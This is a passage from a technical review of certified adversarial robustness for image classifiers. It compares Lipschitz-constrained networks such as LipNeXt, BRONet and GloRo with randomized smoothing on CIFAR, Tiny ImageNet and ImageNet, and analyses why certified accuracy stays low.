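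| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
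| ImageNet | LipNeXt, for 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, for radius 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows for LipNeXt come from separate networks, each trained with radii of up to 1.5 times its test radius. The network tested at radius 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one tested at 36/255.

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier work by 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. At 36/255, LipNeXt is only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet with generated images, and it has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is over a weak baseline, a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy.

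The 256-million-parameter results are safer to quote than the 512-million ones, whose gains may be real or may be misprints. On CIFAR-10, the larger model's clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher, which brings it to roughly the level of an ordinary network, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is only 0.9 points higher. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy is 4.0 points higher at 36/255 and 0.7 points higher at 72/255.

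Among networks trained without generated images, AOL Large, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, with 49.0% compared with 45.9% for the best LipNeXt. Its clean accuracy is 71.6%, about ten points lower than that LipNeXt's.

The more recent *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reaches 63.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 with an 18-layer residual network, well below these figures. Its main aim, though, was to make the network's confidence match its accuracy. The table has no transformers because, as far as Brau and colleagues know, nobody has certified one at comparable radii.

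### What the radii mean for an image

The same radius limits changes to a large image much more strictly than changes to a small one. If a change spreads evenly over all $d$ colour values of an image, a radius $r$ lets each value move by $r/\sqrt d$. The table gives this amount in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Image | Colour values | 36/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 4.60 |
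| Tiny ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

By this measure, radius 1 on ImageNet is about as demanding as 36/255 on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet certificate at 36/255 covers only very small changes to the image. Storing a photograph with 8 bits per colour value rounds each value by up to half a step, and over a 224-by-224 image these errors typically add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 112/255. So even a certificate at 108/255 doesn't guarantee that rounding leaves the network's answer unchanged.

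An attacker who puts a change of length 108/255 entirely on one pixel can move each of its three color values by 62 steps out of 255. Turning a pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which is larger than every radius in the table.

Many changes that look harmless are also much larger than these radii. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 5 steps is a change of length 1.09, almost eight times 36/255. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel is a change of length about 2.2 if neighbouring values typically differ by 10 steps. The network may well classify both changed images correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The same is true of rotation, blur and stickers placed on an object.

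An ℓ2 certificate also gives a small ℓ∞ guarantee. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every change that moves no value by more than 1.95/255. The usual small ℓ∞ test is 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 111/255. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so it would certify slightly less at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 65.1% certified accuracy and 79.2% clean accuracy for a network trained specifically for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255.

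An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the larger ℓ∞ test, 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the clear leaders in that test. These methods presumably limit the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance, since the networks in the table above certify far smaller ℓ2 radii.

### From 0% to 73% on CIFAR-10

An ordinary network has 0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. In 2021, Leino and colleagues reported 58.4% certified accuracy for GloRo, compared with 51.3% and 50.9% for two earlier methods. GloRo's clean accuracy was 77.0%. Li and colleagues had already reached 58.7% certified accuracy in 2019 with orthogonal convolutions, so GloRo's contribution was to match that result with ordinary layers and a better loss.

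Over the next three years, most progress came from new layers and larger networks. The table gives CIFAR-10 results without generated images, as Lai and colleagues list them.

| Year | Network | Kind of layer | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley Large | orthogonal | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| 2022 | SOC-20 | orthogonal | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
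| 2022 | LOT-20 | orthogonal | 18 million | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| 2022 | CPL XL | residual | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | AOL Large | nearly orthogonal | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| 2022 | SOC-20 with certificate regularization | orthogonal | 40 million | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | residual | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
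| 2024 | LiResNet | residual, norms penalized | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |

Certificate regularization subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss on correctly classified images. The network trained with it was also larger, so its row doesn't show how much of the 3.9-point gain over the plain SOC-20 is due to the change in the loss.

Comparing networks at a single radius can be misleading. CPL XL and AOL Large certify almost the same share of images at 36/255, but AOL Large's certified accuracy is 16 points higher at 108/255 and its clean accuracy is 7 points lower. Neither network is better overall, because they trade off accuracy and robustness differently.

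From GloRo in 2021 to LipNeXt in 2026, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 15 points without generated images, and clean accuracy rose by 8 points.

### The layer matters less than the rest of the recipe

Results from separate papers reflect differences in architecture, loss and data as well as in the layer. Lai and colleagues mostly isolated the effect of the layer by putting seven kinds of convolutional layer into the LiResNet architecture and training them with the same loss and the same generated images. Their seven CIFAR-10 scores at 36/255, which Hu and colleagues later listed, were less than two points apart.

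The Cayley layer rose from 61.4% in its original network to 77.7%, and SLL rose from 64.8% to 76.8%. These gains came from changes to everything around the layer, and they moved Cayley ahead of SLL.

This comparison isn't completely fair either, because memory limits allowed only two backbone layers for LOT and six for Cayley, compared with twelve for BRONet's layer. LOT came last, but might have done better at equal depth.

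The top three layers effectively tied, at 78.3%, 78.2% and 78.1%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.4 points, and most of the networks that Chiron and colleagues trained three times varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs. One of the three methods only penalizes layer norms, so exact orthogonality gave no measurable advantage here.

Juston and colleagues report larger gains over SLL on tabular datasets than any in this image comparison, where no layer beat SLL by more than 1.5 points at 36/255. The two studies are hard to compare because small tables call for different networks and the choice of layer may matter more when there is little training data.

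### Loss, architecture and data on ImageNet

Lai and colleagues also started from LiResNet on ImageNet and added their changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from all the rows above it.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Logit-annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Norm-preserving pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
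| Block reflector layers | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| 2 million generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the loss added 1.3 points of certified accuracy, the pooling and the layers added 0.5 each, and the generated images added 3.1. Making the changes in a different order might have divided the gains differently.

The logit annealing loss helped more at larger radii, which is surprising because annealing should help most near the training target. Its gain grew from 1.3 points at 36/255 to 1.8 at 108/255 on ImageNet, and from zero to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with generated images. The loss also has its own offset and temperature, which may explain this pattern better than the annealing does. Without generated images, the loss lowered BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

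Lai and colleagues also compared three losses on CIFAR-100. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added, and 0.284 with logit annealing. These medians evidently cover only correctly classified images, because fewer than half of all test images have a certified radius that large.

Generated images helped much more on CIFAR-10. Adding 4 million of them, 80 times the original training set, raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. The new loss and the block reflector layers added only another 0.2 points. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, generated images added 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255.

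### Larger networks

Before LipNeXt, making a network larger did little to raise certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CPL XL certified 64.4% with 236 million parameters, while LOT-20 certified 64.3% with 18 million. On Tiny ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% at 36/255, less than the 24.7% certified by a network with Sandwich layers and 39 million parameters.

LipNeXt improves more steadily with size, at least on large datasets. Hu and colleagues trained 32-block versions of increasing width on 400 of the ImageNet classes and tested them at radius 1.

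| Width | Approximate parameters | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling of the parameters adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth at a width of 2,048 raises certified accuracy from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32, but it then barely changes up to 128 blocks. With the parameter count fixed at one billion, 32 blocks gave the best result.

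On all 1,000 classes, increasing the model from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues have not shown results for larger models.

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised its certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that even larger versions had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which is why they added generated images.

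The design also helps when models are about the same size. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt has almost the same clean accuracy as the 68-million-parameter BRONet, but its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Certified networks lose some clean accuracy, and the amount depends heavily on training settings. Chiron and colleagues trained the same 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under different Lipschitz limits. They measured certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255 and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at the larger distance of 0.5.

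| Lipschitz limit | Clean | Attacked at 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |

During training, the limit acts like the temperature in the loss, so a limit of 4 has the same effect as a limit of 1 with a temperature of ¼. The network does worse on all three measures with a limit of 1 than with a limit of 4. With a limit of 128, the network can lower its loss without making its predictions certifiable, and certifying an image at 36/255 takes a margin of about 25.6.

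The network with a limit of 128 classifies 32.8% of the images correctly under attack at a distance of 0.5, although it certifies almost none of them at a distance less than a third as large. Its certified accuracy therefore greatly understates its robustness.

Chiron and colleagues' own method chooses the limit automatically. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that best matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out images, and divides the limit by that temperature. The limit settles near 35, which gives 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss lowers clean accuracy to 76.9% and raises certified accuracy to 63.1%, and the network's confidence stays well matched to its accuracy.

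Adversarial training provides no certificate but does better against attacks. On the same architecture without a Lipschitz limit, it reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under attack at 0.5, compared with 53.0% under attack for the network with the offset. An ordinary network had 93.0% clean accuracy but only 0.3% under attack.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. If smoothing uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two classes that the base network predicts most often on noisy copies, the certified radius is

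$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.933)$ is 1.5, because a normal variable lies below 1.5 standard deviations with probability 0.933.

Brau and colleagues show that the certified radius from randomized smoothing is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. After applying $\Phi^{-1}$, each smoothed class probability changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, so the difference between two classes changes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. This constant depends only on the noise, so the certificate doesn't require limiting or knowing the base network's layer norms.

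$p_A$ has no formula, so it must be estimated by sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label and the certificate is allowed to fail with probability 0.001, the best lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and all the remaining probability assigned to the runner-up, 100 copies certify a radius of 0.75 and 10,000 copies certify 1.60. In practice the labels are rarely unanimous, so certifying the same radius takes more copies.

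Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. This objection seems weaker than the one about computation, because when all the copies get the same label, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies.

Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second with GloRo, while smoothing took more than ten hours, or at least 3.6 seconds per image. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most smoothing papers certify at most 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a certified accuracy near 44% is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full test set of 10,000.

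Deterministic certificates also have a gap, because they don't account for rounding errors in the deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) closes this gap by separately bounding how much rounding can change the scores. Murray tested the method on dense networks, so it doesn't yet cover the convolutional networks and LipNeXt in the tables above.

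Smoothing papers and Lipschitz papers usually report certified accuracy at different radii, which makes their results hard to compare. Hu and colleagues tested ImageNet at radius 1 because smoothing papers often use it, but they reported no smoothing result alongside their 22.4%.

On CIFAR-10, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 for a network that combines orthogonal layers with random noise, and 32.4% for a smoothing baseline with $\sigma = 0.5$. The Lipschitz networks above have no published figure at this radius, which is about 191/255. A rough straight-line extrapolation from their results at 36/255 and 108/255 gives about 26% for the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt and about 32% for AOL Large, even without generated images. These estimates suggest that the Lipschitz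 networks trail the hybrid by more than ten points at this radius and come much closer to the smoothing baseline.

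## Finding out why certified accuracy is low

At radius 36/255, GloRo certified 58.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images and missed the other 41.6%. Its clean accuracy of 77.0% and attacked accuracy of 69.2% split the misses into three groups:

- **Plain errors**, 23.0 points: the network misclassifies the unaltered image.
- **Broken predictions**, 7.8 points: the network classifies the image correctly, but the attack found a change within the radius that alters the prediction.
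- **Undecided predictions**, 10.8 points: the prediction is correct and survived the attack, but the certificate could not prove it stable.

A better certificate can help only with the undecided predictions, so even a perfect one would leave this network's certified accuracy at 69.2% or less. Fixing broken predictions requires changing the function the network computes, by training with a larger target radius, more weight on the robust term of the loss, or more data. Plain errors need a separate test to tell whether the network fails to fit its training images or fits them but generalizes badly.

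The same subtraction works for any network if all three accuracies are known. The table shows the results for figures that Leino and colleagues collected, in percent of test images.

| Network | Plain errors | Broken | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LMT | 36.9 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BCP | 34.3 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 23.0 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 58.4 |
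| CIFAR-10, BCOP | 27.6 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Cayley | 24.7 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 59.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GloRo | 64.5 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 22.4 |
| MNIST at radius 1.58, GloRo | 3.0 | 15.1 | 19.1 | 62.8 |

The figures come from separate papers with different architectures and attacks, so only the large differences mean much. On Tiny ImageNet, plain errors outnumber undecided predictions by more than six to one, so a tighter bound would barely matter. On MNIST at the large radius, almost all the loss is in the two groups other than plain errors. BCOP and Cayley, the two networks with orthogonal layers, leave fewer predictions undecided than GloRo, as expected, since orthogonal layers keep the product bound tight.

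A stronger attack can move predictions from the undecided group to the broken group, so it makes sense to run one before working on the certificate. For GloRo, a loose product bound explains at most about half of the undecided group. The rest are either unstable predictions that the attack missed or stable ones that no single global constant can certify for this network.

### Local bounds

The global constant allows for the steepest place anywhere in the input space. A certificate for one image only needs a bound that holds within the radius around that image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compute one for ReLU networks as follows:

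1. Fix a radius $c$. For every hidden unit, compute an interval that contains the unit's input for all changes to the image of length up to $c$.
2. If a unit's whole interval is at or below zero, its output is 0 throughout the region. Delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

The result is a valid bound within distance $c$ of the image, because a unit with a constant output contributes nothing to the difference between two outputs. It is never larger than the product bound, because deleting rows or columns cannot raise a spectral norm.

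The ReLU version of $|x|$ shows how much this can help. For the classifier that uses the sign of $|x|-1$, the layer-norm product certified only half the distance from $x=3$ to the boundary. The unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ stays off for any change to this input smaller than 3. Deleting that unit leaves two layers of norm 1, so the certificate covers the full distance of 2.

In a real network, deleting rows and columns tightens the bound only if they contribute to the layer's largest stretch. Huang and colleagues therefore train with the local bound. They also cap each ReLU at a learned upper limit, so that a unit can be constant at the top as well as at zero, and add a loss term that pushes units into these constant ranges. A clipped version of MinMax works the same way.

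Their main comparison is with box constraint propagation (BCP), which Lee, Lee and Park introduced in 2020. As Huang and colleagues describe it, BCP already uses intervals to build a box and bounds the scores using the overlap between that box and a ball, but the ball still comes from the global layer norms. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 for the same architecture.

| Activation | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Undecided |
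|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| ReLU | BCP with local bound | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 | 10.5 |
| MinMax | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 10.8 |
| MinMax | BCP with local bound | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 9.7 |

With ReLU, the local bound added 3.0 points of certified accuracy, but the undecided group grew slightly. The gain came from a 5-point drop in plain errors. A tighter bound during training constrains the weights less, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. Applying the local bound to an already trained BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

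The local bound also certifies some predictions that the global bound leaves undecided. On the ReLU network trained with the local bound, the global bound certified 51.0% of the images and the attack defeated 35.2% (including images misclassified without an attack), which left 13.8% undecided. The local bound certified 3.3 of those 13.8 percentage points.

These gains take a lot of computation. A global constant is computed once, but a local one needs power iteration for every image and every layer. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 rounds on average to converge. Huang and colleagues save time by computing the local bound only for the 13.8% of images that neither the global bound nor the attack settles. But the attack takes 100 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, which offsets part of the saving unless the attacked accuracy is needed anyway.

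Training can also rely on norms that are too low. Starting each power iteration from the vector saved for that image and layer takes only two rounds per step, but requires storing those vectors for the whole training set. With random starts and two rounds, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy, because the norms used in training were far too low. Using ten rounds with random starts raised certified accuracy to 51.6%. The final certificates also depend on power iteration, which stops when the vector changes by less than 0.001, so its estimate can be below the true norm. A sound version would need an upper bound for each image, such as one computed by Gram iteration.

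### Can a global constant do as well?

Leino and colleagues argue that local bounds are unnecessary in principle. If a two-class network certifies a finite set of images $S$ at radius $c$ with local constants, images in $S$ with different predicted labels must be more than $2c$ apart. Their theorem about well-separated images then applies. The classifier $g$ from that theorem, which is the signed distance to the nearest-neighbour boundary $B$, certifies all of $S$ with a global constant of 1.

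The constant holds across $B$ because the straight line between two inputs on opposite sides crosses $B$, so their distances to $B$ add up to at most the line's length. The certificates are large enough because $|g|$ exceeds $c$ on all of $S$. Any point on $B$ is equally far from two images with different labels, and no image in $S$ is closer to that point. Those two images are more than $2c$ apart, so the point is more than $c$ from everything in $S$.

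(The printed proof uses a separation of only $c$ in the last step, which would give half the radius. The separation of $2c$ that it proves earlier repairs this.)

The theorem rules out the explanation that certified accuracy is low because a global constant cannot certify what local constants can. It is much less useful as a guide to training. The classifier $g$ copies the original network's labels on $S$, so if $S$ is the test set, building $g$ requires the network's test predictions in advance. It labels other images by a nearest-neighbour rule, which may do poorly. The theorem also does not show that training would find $g$.

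Experiments from 2021 are mixed on whether local bounds certify more than global ones. Leino and colleagues point out that GloRo, which uses a global bound, beat BCP, but their GloRo networks used MinMax and the BCP networks used ReLU. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, where both use ReLU, GloRo certifies 49.3% and BCP 51.3%. Since then, networks with global bounds have passed 70% on CIFAR-10 without extra data, so better layers and losses have improved certified accuracy more than local bounds had.

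### Is the network failing to fit its training images?

GloRo misclassifies 23.0% of the unperturbed test images, while the ordinary network in the same comparison misclassifies 14.3%. So roughly 9 points of GloRo's error come with certified training, and the rest would probably remain without it.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not make a network less expressive for classification. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant changes no prediction, so the limit restricts how steep the scores are but not where the decision boundary can go. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only do by memorizing the labels.

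They blame the loss instead. With a well-tuned temperature or hinge margin, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) designed a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reaches either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss. Nobody has trained it to reach both at once.

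A network with good clean accuracy may still be unable to fit its training images robustly. Prach and Lampert tested this by training two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using an offset of √2 for a target radius of 1. Both fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at radius 1, seven times the usual test radius, but much lower certified accuracy on test images at every radius.

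So on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images, capacity was not the main limit. This contradicts the earlier view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, also by Prach and Lampert, that fitting is the bigger difficulty. The long training may explain the disagreement, since a network trained for a tenth as long might well underfit.

The test is easy to repeat on any network. It compares certified accuracy on the training images, without augmentation, with certified accuracy on the test images. If both are low, the network is underfitting, and longer training, a lower temperature, a smaller target radius, or a larger network may help. If only the test accuracy is low, more capacity will probably reduce it further. LipNeXt fits this pattern, since growing it beyond a certain size lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on the much larger ImageNet.

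### How much data robustness needs

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with more epochs on the smaller ones to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. Convolutional and fully connected networks reached similar certified accuracy when trained long enough, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary training.

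The 5-point rule describes the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, the curve starts almost flat because tiny training sets give results near chance. On MNIST, it flattens again as certified accuracy approaches 100%.

Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can need exponentially more data than ordinary learning. In their example, the first $d-1$ coordinates of each input are each 1 or −1 at random. A fixed but arbitrary rule $\varphi$ maps them to a label of 1 or −1, and the last coordinate is that label times a small number $\delta$.

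An ordinary classifier reads the sign of the tiny coordinate and is always right. A classifier that computes $\varphi$ from the large coordinates is also always right, and it is robust because no change shorter than 1 can flip a large coordinate. But a learner isn't given $\varphi$. An attacker can set the tiny coordinate to zero with a change of length $\delta$. The learner must then predict the label from the large coordinates, which it can do only for combinations in its training data.

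For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses $d = 23$. The 22 large coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any learner is right half the time on average, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%.

CIFAR-10 is built differently but shares the awkward feature. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on images that kept only some of the components.

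- Without the 512 strongest components, the images kept about 2% of their variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy.
- The weakest 1,024 of the 3,072 components held 0.02% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached about 39%, against 10% for guessing.
- The strongest 16 components held about 72% of the variance. Ordinary networks fitted the training images almost perfectly but reached only about 43% on the test images.
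- With the strongest 16 and everything after the 512th, but nothing in between, an ordinary network reached 86% and a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35%.

Much of the information that makes ordinary classification easy therefore lies in directions so faint that a small change can erase it. A certified network has to learn from the stronger directions, which generalize less well from the same number of images. This explains why certified networks make more errors on unperturbed images and why extra data helps them so much.

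Brau and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, certified accuracy rose steadily with the number of generated images. They also report that generated images raised it by up to 8 points in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024).

The 4 million generated images that raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 8.3 points amount to more than six doublings of the data, which should have added over 30 points by the 5-point rule. Some of the shortfall is probably because LiResNet started at 69.8%, near the top of the S-curve. The generated images may also be less varied than real ones, and a network that sees 80 times as many images needs more computation to use them. However, Prach and Lampert found that their trend continued when they added generated data to their own smaller networks.

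The limits are clearer for adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes. Bartoldson and colleagues, cited by Brau and colleagues, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 using 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Extrapolating their fitted trend suggests that reaching its plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. Certified training may scale differently, but generated images alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

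### Accuracy against radius

Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 with three losses and many settings. Along the frontier of their results, higher certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. Low temperatures and small hinge margins favored clean accuracy, while high temperatures and large margins favored certified accuracy.

They also derived both ends for the two-class case. The accurate end is the signed distance to the boundary of the most accurate classifier possible. Among classifiers with that accuracy, it has the largest certificates, and each certificate is exact. The robust end is the function with the largest *average* certified radius, where the radius counts as negative for misclassified images. Training with cross-entropy approaches this second function as the temperature grows, because the loss becomes nearly linear in the scores.

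Maximizing the average radius can favor a less accurate classifier. A classifier that gives nine images a radius of 0.5 and misclassifies the tenth with a signed radius of −0.1 averages 0.44, which is higher than the average of a classifier that certifies all ten at 0.4. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the largest average radius can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the classes do not overlap. They suggest adding a weighted hinge term to the average radius, which gives more weight to images that are misclassified or only narrowly classified correctly.

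Temperature also affects generalization. When Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a high temperature kept training and validation accuracy close together, but both stopped improving early. A low temperature gave higher training accuracy and a wider gap that took more images to close. So a network with a small gap and low accuracy probably needs a lower temperature, while one with a large gap needs more data or a higher temperature.

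(Béthune and colleagues also derive a guarantee that 1-Lipschitz networks with a fixed margin generalize whatever their size. But the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so it does not rule out the overfitting that Prach and Lampert saw.)

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent. Some theoretical work constructs data on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that common image benchmarks do not have this problem, because their classes are well separated. Leino and colleagues report that Yang's group showed that functions with small local Lipschitz constants can be both accurate and robust on such data. Prach and Lampert add that people classify these images accurately and are not fooled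 by tiny changes, so a classifier with both properties exists. Béthune and colleagues argue that training can improve robustness at a given accuracy only up to a point, after which further gains reduce accuracy.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable only at large radii. Accuracy has to fall at some radius, because differently labelled images are only so far apart, but on CIFAR-10 that limit seems to be far above 36/255. Prach and Lampert's fully connected network certified nearly all its training images at radius 1, which is possible only if nearly all pairs of training images from different classes are more than 2 apart. Certifying them at 36/255 requires a separation of just 0.28. The trade-off at this radius is therefore mostly a result of learning from too few images, and more data should make it possible to improve accuracy and robustness together. The evidence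 is weaker at larger radii, because a photograph can be far from every training image of another class and still be ambiguous to a person.
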